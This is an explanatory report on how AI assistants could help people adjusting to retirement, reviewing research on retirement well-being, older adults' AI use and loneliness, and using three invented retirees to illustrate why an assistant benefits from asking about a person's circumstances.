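# What good AI assistance for people going through retirement would look like

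## Retirement and the assistants that retirees use

Retirement is the withdrawal from paid work in later life, usually around the age at which a person can draw a pension. Researchers use "retirement adjustment" to mean both the process of getting used to life after work and how well a person fares in it. AI assistants are systems that answer questions, help with plans, hold conversations or carry out tasks, by text or voice. They have obvious uses for retirees, who have pension and insurance forms to fill in just as they lose the routine of the working week, and some of whom live alone. It is harder to say what an assistant should do for them, because people leave work in such different ways.

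### Forms of retirement

*A conceptual framework addressing the complex labour market dynamics* (Leinonen, Boets and colleagues, 2022) treats retirement as a process, whereas older research mostly treated it as an event, the day a person stops working. It describes this process by whether a person has a job and whether they draw a pension. A person may collect a pension and still work two days a week, or be out of work at 62 with no pension yet. Some people give up an early pension to return to a job.

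People retire gradually in several ways. In phased retirement, they work fewer hours for the same employer. Others take a bridge job, a new and often lighter or shorter job, after their main career ends. Some stop working completely and return later. According to *The Importance of Bridge Jobs in America Today* (Cahill, 2020), such arrangements have been a feature of older Americans' working lives for decades.

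Gradual retirements are still less common than workers expect. In January 2026, the Employee Benefit Research Institute (EBRI), an American research body, surveyed about a thousand workers and a thousand retirees. Almost half of the workers expected a gradual transition, while three in four retirees had stopped work fully (EBRI, 2026). The median worker expected to retire at 65, and the median retiree had left at 62, according to EBRI's *2026 Retirement Confidence Survey Finds Americans Less Confident About Retirement* (2026). Part of that gap may be a difference between generations, since the retirees made their plans years ago. But PLANSPONSOR's *Retirement Confidence Among Workers, Retirees Slips to Lowest Point* reported from the same survey that 46% of retirees left earlier than they had planned. The most common reason, given by 41%, was a health problem or disability.

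Retiring early can be good news or bad. In the Society of Actuaries' *Financial Shocks, Caregiving Gaps and Inflation Pressures Persist* (2026), 59% of retirees had retired sooner than they expected and 6% later. Those with lower incomes retired early mainly because their health changed. Better-off retirees more often cited dissatisfaction with the job or reaching their savings goal early, according to a Society of Actuaries infographic. Unemployment can also force people out of the labour market altogether, as *The transition to retirement and subsequent physical health* (2026) points out.

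Three invented Americans illustrate how much these routes differ, and they will reappear as test cases. Anna is 65 and was a nurse. She retired by choice, and her husband still works, so the household has a wage and Anna is home alone on weekdays. Tom is 62. His employer laid him off, he lives alone, and he has a bad back and little saved. He is old enough to claim a reduced Social Security pension but three years short of the usual age for Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. Ruth is 68. She left a cleaning job she disliked and is content.

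Whether Tom is retired depends on the definition. Leinonen and colleagues cite a review that sorted the definitions in earlier studies into eight types, including being out of the labour force, drawing retirement income, having left one's main employer and calling oneself retired. Tom has left his main employer. If he is still sending out job applications, he remains in the labour force, and until he claims Social Security he has no retirement income. Some studies of "retirees" would therefore include him and others would not, and that alone will make their averages differ. An assistant can't infer much from the word "retired" either. A man in Tom's position may want help finding work, so it would be a mistake for the assistant to begin by congratulating him on his new freedom.

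### What work supplies besides pay

The best-known account of what people lose with a job comes from the social psychologist Marie Jahoda, who studied an Austrian village after its textile factory closed during the Great Depression. Besides income, Jahoda argued, employment supplies five things that nobody takes a job in order to get:

- a structure for the day, the week and the year
- regular contact with people outside the family
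- a share in some collective purpose, and with it the sense of being useful to others
- status
- activity, because a job sets goals from outside that get people moving

A use for one's skills is not on the list. For a nurse of forty years' standing it probably belongs there.

Jahoda thought that hobbies and volunteering could supply some of this but would rarely replace a job completely. In *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023) pooled the studies that had measured these five benefits and found that retired people reported almost as little of them as unemployed people did, though retirees were less short of money. Most retirees adjust well, even though this finding alone would predict widespread misery among them. One reason may be that the five benefits and income together accounted for only 19% of the variation in mental health. Another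 is that a person can go without something and not miss it. Ruth, for example, was glad to lose the firm timetable her job had given her days.

So the list is more useful as a set of questions than as a diagnosis. Anna has lost her colleagues and the daily use of her training but not her income. Tom has lost everything on the list and his pay. If both ask an assistant how to fill the week and it suggests a walking group, that might ease Tom's isolation (if his back allows it), but Anna's skills would still go unused.

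### Four kinds of help

In May 2026, AARP, a membership organisation for Americans over 50, asked 19 people in that age range to keep a three-day diary about AI, and interviewed 12 of them at greater length. The sample is too small to show how common their experiences are, but AARP's *Applied AgeTech in Real Life* (2026) gives unusually concrete examples, which fall into four categories.

**Information.** Charles, who is in the study's oldest group, asked an assistant what questions to ask a firm bidding to install a heat pump. He printed the questions, gave them to the technician, and later had the assistant review the bids. Carrie asked for a script for calling her internet provider and cut her bill from $90 a month to $30. Charles would not use an assistant for health questions because he felt he could not risk a wrong answer.

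**Planning.** The assistant helps people organize their own aims. Vicki gives an assistant her loose thoughts and gets back a list of next steps. When Albert wanted to travel, the assistant first asked for his starting point, dates, budget and preferred kind of trip.

**Conversation.** Mark drives an hour each way to work and spends some of the time chatting with an assistant he has named Buddy. Julie talks to Ash, an app for therapeutic support, at two or three in the morning when nobody else is awake. Assistants designed or used mainly for company are called companion chatbots, and some firms sell devices made for this purpose.

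**Carrying out tasks.** AARP found that participants knew AI mainly as a tool for research, planning and answering questions, and that they wanted it to do more of the work itself, including physical work around the house. One of the few exceptions was Vicki, who was experimenting with having an assistant sort her raw tax records into the same columns as the previous year's, a job that usually takes her weeks. Having an assistant act is riskier than asking it for advice, because a wrongly filed tax form is already a problem, while a wrong answer about the form does no harm until somebody acts on it.

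Larger surveys suggest that practical help appeals to older people more than company does. In AARP's *Navigating the World of AI* (2026), 74% of people over 50 were interested in translation and 66% in fraud detection and financial planning, compared with 38% for emotional support. Wolfe (2025), in *Caregiving Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Older Adults*, asked 28 people aged 65 to 84 which features they might adopt. Appointment reminders were the most popular, chosen by 25 people. Access to information such as news and weather was chosen by 22, and help with shopping and help with social connection by 17 each. People may not use every feature they say they might adopt, and "social connection" could mean talking to a machine or using one to reach a friend.

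### How many older people use them

Estimates of how many older Americans use AI range from about a fifth to nearly four fifths, largely because surveys count different things. In AARP's autumn 2025 technology survey, 30% of people over 50 used AI, up from 18% a year earlier and, according to The News International's *Why more retirees are turning to AI chatbots than ever* (2026), 9% in 2023. Only 19% used tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and 59% had no interest in them. The University of Michigan National Poll on Healthy Aging, which also counted voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri, put use at 55% in February 2025. When AARP asked people to rate their experience with AI of any kind, just 23% said they had never used it, and one respondent's examples of AI included Netflix recommendations.

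Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports the newest figures by age, from a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. The percentages are shares of everyone in each age group, including non-users.

| Use of AI chatbots | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Daily | 31% | 34% | 19% | 7% |
| To search for information | 54% | 53% | 37% | 20% |
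| For medical advice | 27% | 25% | 17% | 11% |
| For emotional support or advice | 20% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| For companionship | 7% | 6% | 2% | 1% |

In 2024 the corresponding figures for any use were 25% at ages 50 to 64 and 12% at 65 and over. Pew has since reworded the question, so the size of the rise is uncertain, though AARP's figures also show an increase. Among people over 65 who use chatbots, roughly half have asked for medical advice and about one in twenty use them for companionship. The University of Michigan National Poll on Healthy Aging found that a higher share, 12% of everyone over 50, used AI for "social connection", but that term is looser and the poll included smart speakers.

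Age is an imperfect stand-in for retirement, since many people in their early sixties still work. The Society of Actuaries asked retirees directly and found that 26% actively used AI, compared with 46% of people aged 45 or over who had not yet retired. It published those numbers in May 2026, but the 26% also appears in an infographic for its 2024 survey, so the current figure is probably higher.

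Most older people do not use a chatbot. Pew Research Center (2026) found that most non-users of all ages are uninterested and have no plans to start. Ruth would be typical of her age group if she never opened one. Tom's case is more difficult because, in the Michigan poll, people in fair or poor physical health were less interested in using AI day to day than people in better health (29% against 36%). An assistant may therefore have the most trouble reaching some of the people who would gain most from it.

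### How to read the evidence

Usage figures don't show whether an assistant does its users any good, and the effects of retirement itself are similarly hard to measure. Comparing retirees with workers of the same age is misleading, because ill health pushes people out of work and also makes them miserable.

A made-up example shows how misleading such a comparison can be. Suppose that retiring has no effect on mood, but that half of people in poor health are in low spirits, compared with a tenth of healthy people. If 10% of workers and 40% of retirees are in poor health, then 14% of workers and 26% of retirees will be in low spirits. Retirement would appear to nearly double the risk, even though the whole difference comes from health. Paul and colleagues' comparison of employed and retired people could mislead in the same way, because it compares the groups at a single point in time.

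Surveys that follow people over time partly solve this problem by comparing each person with their own past. The Health and Retirement Study, from which Cahill drew 26 years of data, is an American example. If Tom was already low at 60, two years before the layoff, such a survey can record that, so his earlier low mood isn't attributed to retirement. It is harder to separate the effects of retirement from those of other events at about the same time. If Tom's back gave out in the year he was laid off, his answers alone can't separate the effects of the two.

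An instrumental-variable study uses an outside cause, usually the pension age, that moves some people into retirement whatever their health or mood. Suppose 30% of people just under the pension age have retired and 50% of people just over it, and the older group scores half a point better on a mood questionnaire. The two groups are almost the same age and should otherwise be alike, so the extra half-point must come from the additional fifth who retired. The effect of retiring is then 0.5 divided by 0.2, or 2.5 points per person. This estimate is valid only if reaching the pension age affects mood solely through retirement. It would be wrong if, for example, receiving a pension cheered people up while they were still working. The result also applies only to people who retire because they have reached the pension age. That group may include Anna, but it excludes Tom, because his employer made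 the decision.

Randomised trials are the most direct test of whether an assistant helps retirees. Researchers can't randomly assign people to retire, but they can randomly choose which of 200 retirees receive an assistant. With enough people, the two groups will start out similar in health, money and temperament, so a later difference between them comes from the assistant or from chance, and researchers can estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. If the comparison group received nothing, the benefit may have come from the attention of the research staff. Trials also tend to be short and to rely on volunteers, and the results can be biased if people who dislike the assistant drop out.

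Because studies use different questionnaires, researchers often convert their results into standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores in a group are spread. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. If the standard deviation on the mood questionnaire is 5 points, a gain of 2.5 points is half a standard deviation, which would move someone from the middle of the group to above about 69% of it. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move them above 58%, and a gain of 0.8 above 79%. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Because these are averages, a gain of 0.2 could mean a slight gain for everybody, or a large one for Tom and none for Anna or Ruth.

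## Who adjusts well to retirement and who does not

Most people are about as satisfied with life after they retire as they were before. A minority fare worse and some fare better. Researchers have several theories about why outcomes vary, and the theories conflict most on people like Anna, who chose to leave skilled work she had done for decades.

### What the theories predict

The oldest theories were about ageing in general. In 1961 the social scientists Elaine Cumming and William Henry proposed disengagement theory, the idea that older people and society gradually let go of each other, to the benefit of both. Robert Havighurst championed the opposite view, activity theory, in which people stay satisfied by keeping busy and replacing the roles they lose. Cumming and Henry would have expected Anna to settle into her quiet weekdays, while Havighurst would have encouraged her to fill them.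 Neither theory accounts well for differences between people, and both are now mainly of historical interest.

According to role theory, a job is central to a person's identity and standing, so losing it should lower well-being, most of all in people who were attached to their work. Robert Atchley, an American gerontologist, objected that people draw their identity from several sources. In his continuity theory, people keep their family ties, friendships, skills and habits after they retire. *Continuity in Well-Being in the Transition to Retirement*, a review of the research, gives the example of a retired firefighter who still thinks of himself as a firefighter. Atchley expected well-being to change little as long as people could go on using the skills their work had required.

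In the life course perspective, adjustment also depends on how a person leaves work, what earlier upheavals they have been through, and what is happening in the lives of people close to them, such as whether a husband has retired yet.

Mo Wang, Kène Henkens and Hanna van Solinge combined these ideas in the resource-based dynamic model. They define resources as whatever a person can draw on to meet their needs, and distinguish six kinds: physical, financial, social, emotional, cognitive and motivational. Memory is a cognitive resource, for example, and the ability to adjust one's goals is a motivational one. In this model, well-being should fall when resources shrink and recover when the person rebuilds them.

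Applied to the three test cases, the newer theories suggest the following changes in well-being:

| Theory | Anna | Tom | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role theory | A fall, since nursing was a large part of who she was | A fall, since he lost his role against his will | No fall, and perhaps a gain |
| Continuity theory | Little change if she can still use her skills | Uncertain, since he has less outside work to carry on with | Little change |
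| Life course perspective | Good, because she chose to go, though she is out of step with her husband | Poor, because the layoff came early and he had no say | Good, because she chose to go |
| Resource model | A small dip, from less company | A fall, from less money and company on top of a bad back | A gain, if the job took more out of her than it gave |

Role theory would lead an assistant to suggest that Anna find a new role, while continuity theory would lead it to suggest another outlet for her old one. *Retirement Adjustment Framework* (Fadeeva, Simmons and colleagues, 2025), which reports interviews with 28 retired people in north-east England, suggests that each approach suits some people. Rachel, a former midwife, began volunteering to read with children because she still enjoyed helping. Ronald, a former head teacher, avoided conversations about changes at his old school because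 he could no longer do anything about them, and he thought the distance was healthy. Continuity theory would support recommending classroom volunteering to Ronald, but following that advice might well make him miserable.

The resource model fits both Rachel and Ronald, but only because it doesn't predict what a given person will gain or lose by retiring. If Anna's mood drops, one can always find some resource that has shrunk. Fadeeva and colleagues also cite the criticism that changes in resources account for only a small part of the changes in retirees' well-being. The six kinds of resource are still a useful checklist of what someone might lack.

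Adjustment can change over time, which complicates all of these predictions. Atchley suggested that retirement often begins with a honeymoon of new freedom, followed by disenchantment as everyday problems appear, and then by a more realistic routine. If so, Anna could be delighted in her second month and low in her tenth, and a study that surveyed her only once would miss the change.

### How many people struggle

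On average, retirement has little effect on well-being. *Continuity in Well-Being in the Transition to Retirement* reviewed 32 studies that measured people before and after they retired. Most found that well-being stayed stable or improved, and only two found a negative effect overall. In more recent data, *Historical and Cross-Country Differences in Life Satisfaction Across Retirement* found that life satisfaction rose by 0.14 points soon after retirement in Germany, from an average of about 7, and did not change in Switzerland. *Wellbeing and Retirement in Europe* (2025) pooled 12 studies and found a larger benefit of 0.38 standard deviations. That figure is less reliable because most of the research in that review compared different people at a single point in time, and nearly half did not account for important differences between them.

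These averages include both people who do better around retirement and people who do worse. In a Swedish survey of 1,735 people, depressive symptoms fell in 53.5% around retirement, stayed the same in 23.7% and rose in 22.9% (*Psychosocial working characteristics before retirement and depressive symptoms across the retirement transition*). Some of those rises will reflect the ordinary variation in anyone's mood questionnaire scores from one survey to the next.

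Researchers use growth mixture modelling to pick out lasting patterns. They take each person's scores over several years and assume that the sample contains a few hidden groups, each with its own typical curve. They calculate which curves and group sizes would best account for the scores, first for one group, then for two, three and so on. Finally, they choose the number of groups that fits the data well and sorts people clearly.

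Wang (2007), in *Profiling retirees in the retirement transition and adjustment process*, applied this technique to two samples from the Health and Retirement Study, of 994 and 1,066 people, and found three patterns of well-being. *Well-being trajectories and dynamic resource shifts in the transitions of retirement* (2025), a Taiwanese study that also summarises earlier results, reports how common each pattern was. Well-being stayed stable for 69% to 74% of Wang's retirees, many of whom had planned ahead or taken bridge jobs. For another 22% to 27%, it fell and later recovered; many of them had health problems or had retired earlier than expected. It improved for about 4%, who had left stressful jobs. Ruth would fit in this last group.

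Researchers elsewhere have found different proportions. Pinquart and Schindler (2007), in *Changes of Life Satisfaction in the Transition to Retirement*, studied 1,456 Germans. Heybroek, Haynes and Baxter (2015), in *Life Satisfaction and Retirement in Australia*, used an Australian household survey. The Taiwanese study followed 1,329 people. Katajapuu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Well‐Being Trajectories Before and After Statutory Retirement*, had the largest sample, 5,076 employees of the City of Helsinki.

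| Study | Little change | Worse, at least for a time | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Wang | 69–74% | 22–27% | about 4% |
| Germany, Pinquart and Schindler | 76% | 9% | 15% |
| Australia, Heybroek and colleagues | 40% | 46% | 14% |
| Taiwan, *Well-being trajectories and dynamic resource shifts* | no such group | 25% | 75%, slightly |
| Finland, Katajapuu and colleagues | 85% | 3% | 12% |

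A quarter is a reasonable working figure for the share of retirees who struggle, but the share depends on who is counted. The Finnish researchers included only people who took the ordinary state pension and left out those who retired through disability, so their results apply to somebody like Anna but offer little evidence about Tom. The Taiwanese study counted people as retired once they started drawing a pension, and 28% of them were still working full time.

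The results also depend on the researchers' choices. The Taiwanese team accepted only groups that contained at least a fifth of the sample, so they could not have found a group as small as Wang's 4%. When they tried three groups instead of two, they got 70% stable, 19% declining and 11% improving, which is much closer to the American result. *Exploring variations in subjective well-being among Norwegian retirees* found just one pattern of life satisfaction, a stable one. Katajapuu and colleagues warn that such groups are statistical approximations of how people vary. It would be a mistake for an assistant to treat them as types of person and decide which type it is talking to.

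People whose satisfaction rises at retirement may still be less satisfied than people whose satisfaction doesn't change. The World Database of Happiness entry *Study Pinquart & Schindler (2007)* lists the satisfaction of each German group just after retirement, on a scale from 0 to 10. The 1,110 people whose satisfaction hardly changed averaged 7.6. The 219 whose satisfaction had just risen markedly averaged 5.9, close to the 5.5 of the 127 whose satisfaction had dropped. The satisfaction of the 219 had also been falling before retirement and kept falling afterwards, while the 127 eventually returned to their old level.

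Similarly, in Taiwan, the group that declined was already worse off before it retired. These people started at about 6 out of 10, against 8.4 for the others, and lost roughly a point at each of the two later stages. Before retirement, only 33% of them rated their health as good, compared with 55% of the others, and fewer had a spouse or a full-time job. The surveys were three or four years apart, so some of the decline may be due to ageing.

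Chia, Hartanto and Tov (2024), in *Retirement and life satisfaction among middle-aged and older adults*, dealt with that problem by allowing for changes that come with age. Among 532 retirees in Singapore, they too found one group whose satisfaction fell, one whose satisfaction was stable after retirement and one whose satisfaction rose. People whose satisfaction fell had less social support than those whose satisfaction rose, and were more prone to worry and low mood. They also had higher incomes, which doesn't fit the resource model well. Perhaps well-paid people lose more status when they retire, but that is a guess.

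Tom's case shows how hard it is to apply findings about groups to one person. The Germans whose satisfaction jumped at retirement were mostly younger men of modest means, and many had been unemployed. Drawing a pension ended their unemployment, and Tom might feel the same relief when he claims Social Security, although his reduced pension may do less for him than the German system did for them. But Tom is also younger, has no partner and was forced out of work by circumstances, which was typical of the 18% in Australia whose satisfaction started low and fell further.

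### Which resources matter most

*A meta-analysis of retirement adjustment predictors* (La Rue, Haslam and Steffens, 2022) combined 139 samples from 125 research reports, covering 78,632 people. It calculated the correlation between each of five factors and good adjustment, measured by life satisfaction, mental health and similar outcomes. A correlation of 0 means that knowing one thing doesn't help predict the other, and 1 means that it allows a perfect prediction.

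| What they measured | Correlation with good adjustment |
|---|---|
| Social participation | 0.23 |
| Physical health | 0.22 |
| Marital relationship | 0.18 |
| Finances | 0.17 |
| Conditions of leaving work | 0.15 |

Social participation is clearly more strongly correlated with adjustment than any of the other factors except health, but all five correlations are weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one thing that goes with variation in the other, so social participation accounts for about 5% of the differences in adjustment. Even if the five factors did not overlap, together they would account for less than a fifth, and they surely do overlap, since poor health reduces savings and keeps people at home.

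Suppose retirees are split into a more sociable half and a less sociable half. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.23 means that about 57 in 100 of the more sociable half will adjust better than the typical retiree, compared with about 43 in 100 of the less sociable half. An assistant that guessed how Tom was coping only from how often he saw other people would do a little better than a coin toss.

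The averages also hide big differences between studies. For social participation, La Rue and colleagues expect four in five new results to fall between 0 and 0.43. Part of the spread comes from combining different things. Within physical health, symptoms such as trouble breathing had a correlation of 0.43 with adjustment, compared with only 0.13 for having a diagnosed illness. An assistant would learn more by asking Tom what his back stops him doing than by asking for his diagnosis. Within social participation, the highest correlation, 0.40, was for how easy people found it to keep up their social lives. That figure is based on just 548 people, and somebody who finds it easy to keep up with friends after retiring has arguably adjusted already, so the two measures may partly overlap.

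Some popular advice gets little support. Whether people retired gradually or all at once made no detectable difference. Financial planning had a correlation of 0.07 with adjustment, too small to distinguish from zero, while income had one of 0.17. Control over when and whether to retire had a correlation of about 0.10. One might expect a higher figure, given the earlier studies cited in *The Impact of Retirement on Happiness and Loneliness in Poland* that linked involuntary retirement to lower life satisfaction and more loneliness. But La Rue and colleagues left out groups who had retired early because of disability, which probably removed some of the people for whom forced retirement is worst.

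The correlations also don't establish what causes what. Of the 125 reports, 88 measured everything at one time, and only three described anything like an experiment. Retirees with friends may be more cheerful partly because cheerful people find it easier to keep friends. If an assistant persuaded Tom to join a club, he might not get the benefit that the 0.23 correlation would imply if it were causal. The correlations may also be changing over time, because more recent studies report weaker links with social participation and stronger ones with money.

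### Why an assistant should ask

Suppose an assistant guesses, from a few facts about a user, whether that person is struggling with retirement. Of 100 retirees, 25 are struggling and 75 are not, and the guess is right 80% of the time in both groups, which is far more accurate than the correlations above would allow.

The assistant then flags 20 of the 25 people who are struggling and misses 5. It also flags 15 of the 75 who are fine, so 43% of the 35 people it flags have no problem. As a former cleaner in her late sixties, Ruth could easily be one of those 15. If the guess were right only 57% of the time, the assistant would flag about 46 people, and about 32 of them would be fine.

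Many of the flags are wrong because contented retirees outnumber the others three to one, so even a small error rate among them produces a lot of errors. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how useful the assistant is. An assistant that assumed everyone was fine would be right about 75 people in 100, nearly as many as the 80 in the example, but would miss everyone who needs help.

The harm from a wrong guess depends on what the assistant does next. If it sends Ruth advice on coping with loss, it wastes her time and may offend her. If it asks how she is finding retirement, she can simply say she's enjoying it. If the assistant asks everyone who wants help with retirement, not just those it has flagged, it will also reach the five people the guess would have missed. Some people will still say they are fine when they aren't. Peter, another retiree whom Fadeeva and colleagues interviewed, said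 he had needed a reason to get out of bed and a reason to stay out of the pub, but he might not have told an AI assistant about the pub.

The assistant should therefore ask which resource the person is short of before it offers help. Suppose Tom says he wants to get out of the house more. He may be staying in because his back hurts, because he is worried about money or because he has nobody to meet. A list of local clubs would help only with the last of these. The assistant could find out the reason by asking what is keeping him at home, and might then suggest seeing a physiotherapist or checking which benefits he can claim.

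Answers also go out of date. Well-being fell and then recovered for about a quarter of the retirees in Wang's study, so what Anna says in her first month is a poor basis for advice a year later, and the assistant should check that it still holds before relying on it. Many requests need no such question, and if Ruth asks when the next bus leaves, the assistant should just tell her.

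## Loneliness and what retirement does to it

Among Europeans who retire because they have reached pension age, researchers find no clear change in loneliness at first and a modest fall some years later, even though retirees lose the daily company of colleagues. People who had no choice about leaving work report more loneliness than those who chose to go. Both findings are about loneliness in a narrow sense, which is different from being alone.

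### Being alone and being lonely

Loneliness is the distressing sense that one's relationships fall short of what one wants. Social isolation means having few contacts, whether or not one minds. *The relationship between retirement, social isolation and loneliness* (Kenny, Doherty and colleagues, 2025) measures isolation in an English survey by giving people one point for living alone, one for belonging to no clubs or organisations, and one each for being in touch less than once a month with friends, with their children and with other relatives. It counts anyone with two or more points as isolated. Someone else could work out most of this score, but they would have to ask the person whether they are lonely.

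Solitude is time spent alone, often by choice. If Ruth spends most afternoons by herself with the radio on and enjoys them, she has solitude but isn't lonely. Somebody else may feel lonely at a family dinner. *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys* (Hughes, Waite and colleagues, 2004) compared loneliness with several signs of isolation, including marital status and living arrangements, among 2,182 older Americans. None of these signs accounted for more than 5% of the differences in loneliness. An assistant can therefore infer very little about whether Tom is lonely from the fact that he lives alone.

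Depression is harder to separate from loneliness. It is an illness of persistent low mood or loss of interest, often with tiredness and poor sleep, and it can affect people who have plenty of company. In Hughes and colleagues' sample, loneliness correlated at 0.48 with depressive symptoms, about twice the correlation between social participation and good adjustment to retirement. Part of that overlap is artificial, because the depression questionnaire includes a question about feeling lonely. People can also be lonely without being depressed. *Behavioral Activation and Mindfulness Interventions in Reducing Loneliness and Improving Well-Being* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a Hong Kong trial of telephone support whose participants were all lonely but averaged between 2 and 3 points out of 27 on a depression questionnaire, though excluding people with psychiatric disorders kept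 that average down. An assistant that mistakes depression for loneliness may recommend a walking group to someone who needs to see a doctor.

In the 1970s the American sociologist Robert Weiss divided loneliness into two kinds. Emotional loneliness comes from lacking a partner or other close attachment, and social loneliness from lacking a circle of friends. According to *Alone in the COVID‐19 lockdown*, Weiss thought that each kind had its own remedy, so a widower who misses his wife would get little comfort from joining a bowls club. The distinction holds up fairly well in surveys. In *Social, Emotional, and Existential Loneliness*, Van Tilburg (2020) analysed the answers of 1,316 Dutch people aged 61 and over and found that the questions about each kind formed a separate cluster, although people who scored high on one kind tended to score high on the other.

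If Anna is lonely, her loneliness seems to be social, because she has a husband but has lost her colleagues. He is out all day, though, so she may miss him more than she misses the ward. Tom could lack both a close relationship and a wider social circle.

### The three-question scale

Most large surveys measure loneliness with three questions from a 20-item questionnaire developed at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Hughes and colleagues selected the questions to make a scale short enough for telephone interviews. Researchers usually call it the UCLA three-item scale.

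- "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" This question comes closest to emotional loneliness.
- "How often do you feel left out?" People tend to feel this about a particular group of friends or relatives.
- "How often do you feel isolated from others?" This one is mostly about having too little contact.

"Hardly ever" scores 1, "some of the time" 2 and "often" 3, so totals run from 3 to 9. Many researchers, including Kenny and colleagues, count a total of 6 or more as lonely. If Tom answers "some of the time" to all three questions, he scores 6 and counts as lonely. A widower who often lacks companionship but hardly ever feels left out or isolated scores 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 and does not. The cut-off can therefore miss people whose loneliness is entirely emotional.

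The short scale has a correlation of 0.82 with the full one, which makes it good enough for comparing groups but less suitable for judging one person. In *Measuring loneliness* (2018), Britain's Office for National Statistics recommends the questions for surveys but warns that they are not a tool for diagnosing loneliness in individuals.

### When a smaller circle is a choice

Older people have fewer contacts and often don't mind. The psychologist Laura Carstensen's explanation, socioemotional selectivity theory, is based on how much time people think they have left. According to *Taking time seriously* (1999), people who see the future as open-ended give priority to learning, so they value new acquaintances, who might teach them something or bring them opportunities. People who see their time as limited care more about how they feel now, so they would put their effort into the relationships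 that matter most to them and let the others lapse.

If so, older people should lose mainly peripheral contacts, and *Selective narrowing of social networks across adulthood* reports that they do. The researchers followed people of all adult ages and found that networks grew in early adulthood and then shrank steadily, mostly through the loss of these contacts, while the number of close ones stayed fairly stable. The narrowing begins long before retirement. *Social and emotional patterns in adulthood* (1992) used interviews with 50 people, conducted over 34 years, and found that they saw less of both acquaintances and close friends from early adulthood onwards.

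A job supplies many peripheral contacts, and some retirees must be glad to be rid of them. Ruth may not miss anyone from her old workplace. If so, an assistant that noticed her contacts had halved and suggested ways of meeting people would be trying to fix something she had done on purpose.

The theory has two weaknesses as a guide to retirement. First, the evidence that people feel better when they see their time as limited is weaker than it once looked. In *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory*, Chu and Carstensen (2022) acknowledge several studies in which such people felt no better than others, and sometimes felt worse. Second, the theory describes what people do when they can choose, but Tom's employer ended his contact with his workmates, and we don't know whether he would have dropped them himself. Anna is only 65, and if she sees retirement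 as the start of a long new stage of life, the theory would predict that she wants to meet new people.

Caring more about close relationships can also make people harder to satisfy. According to *Understanding and Addressing Older Adults' Loneliness*, people who see their time as limited expect more intimacy from others. Someone with three good friends could therefore become lonelier without losing any of them.

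### What happens to loneliness after retirement

*The impact of retirement on loneliness in Europe* (Guthmuller, Heger and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest causal evidence. It uses survey data on 19,699 people in 13 European countries and Israel, who answered the three loneliness questions in 2013, in 2015 and in late 2019 or early 2020. Its instrumental variable is the official pension age, which differs between countries and often between men and women. Reaching that age raised the share of people who had retired by about 27 percentage points.

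The table gives their estimates for people who retired between 2013 and 2015, in points on the scale from 3 to 9. "Weak" means the result passes only the loosest commonly used significance test, which gives a false positive one time in ten when there is no real effect. "Unclear" means the result doesn't pass that test.

| Group | Change by 2015, soon after retiring | Further change by 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
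| Everyone | +0.14 (unclear) | −0.30 |
| Less educated | +0.02 (unclear) | −0.19 (unclear) |
| Better educated | +0.21 (unclear) | −0.34 |
| Men | −0.10 (unclear) | −0.23 (unclear) |
| Women | +0.34 (weak) | −0.36 |
| Women whose partner had not retired by 2015 | +0.81 (weak) | −0.92 |
| Women whose partner had retired by 2015 | +0.19 (unclear) | −0.11 (unclear) |

The later fall of 0.30 points is about a quarter of a standard deviation. It is equivalent to three in ten people moving one of their answers down a step, such as from "often" to "some of the time". By then, participants had been retired for about four to six years. They had also taken up an average of half a new activity each and were 13 percentage points more likely to take part in a group activity, which may be why they felt less isolated.

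The second column measures change from 2015, when these people had already retired, so the total change since before retirement is the sum of the two columns. Women became about a third of a point lonelier and then about a third of a point less lonely, ending roughly where they started. For the whole sample, the net fall in loneliness may be closer to an eighth of a standard deviation than a quarter, but the early change is too uncertain to be sure.

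The fall was clearest among the better educated, who also accounted for most of the growth in group activities. But the difference between the estimates for the two education groups is small enough to be due to chance, so less educated people like Ruth may benefit too.

The figure for women whose partners had not retired is directly relevant to Anna. A rise of 0.81 points is large, and the women reported it mainly as a lack of companionship and a feeling of being left out, much less as isolation, which would fit someone who misses her husband during the day. But the estimate is based on only 1,801 women, and the plausible range runs from a slight fall to a rise of about 1.7 points. Guthmuller and colleagues also tested many groups, which made it more likely that one would show a weak effect by chance. About two thirds of the partners who were still working in 2015 had retired by the last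 interview, which may partly explain why these women's loneliness then fell. An assistant shouldn't tell Anna that her first year will be lonely, but if she says it is, the finding is a good reason to ask about her husband's plans.

In the same survey, symptoms of depression also stayed the same at first and fell later, but they fell mainly among men, whereas the changes in loneliness were clearer among women. This is another reason for an assistant to treat loneliness and depression as separate problems.

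The English results look less encouraging. Kenny and colleagues followed 3,758 people, of whom 766 had newly retired, and found that 19.5% of both retirees and non-retirees were lonely. After they adjusted for differences such as age, health and wealth, the odds ratio for loneliness was 0.96, where 1 means no difference. The newly retired were less likely to be isolated at first, with an odds ratio of 0.76, but that difference had faded by the later surveys. Their lower isolation did not come with less loneliness, which is what one would expect if the two are only loosely connected.

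### People who had no choice

We can learn little about Tom from any of this, because the pension-age method excludes him and Kenny and colleagues did not separate people by their reasons for leaving work.

*Effect of retirement on loneliness* (Hagani, Clare and colleagues, 2024) used surveys of people over 50 in the United States, Australia and China to compare loneliness among retirees and people who had not retired. In the United States, 19.3% of retirees were lonely, compared with 15.7% of people who had not retired. The gap in Australia was smaller and could have been due to chance. In China, retirees were much less likely to be lonely than others, at 10.0% compared with 17.1%. In Australia and the United States, people who had retired involuntarily were the loneliest and those who had retired by choice were the least lonely, with people still at work in between.

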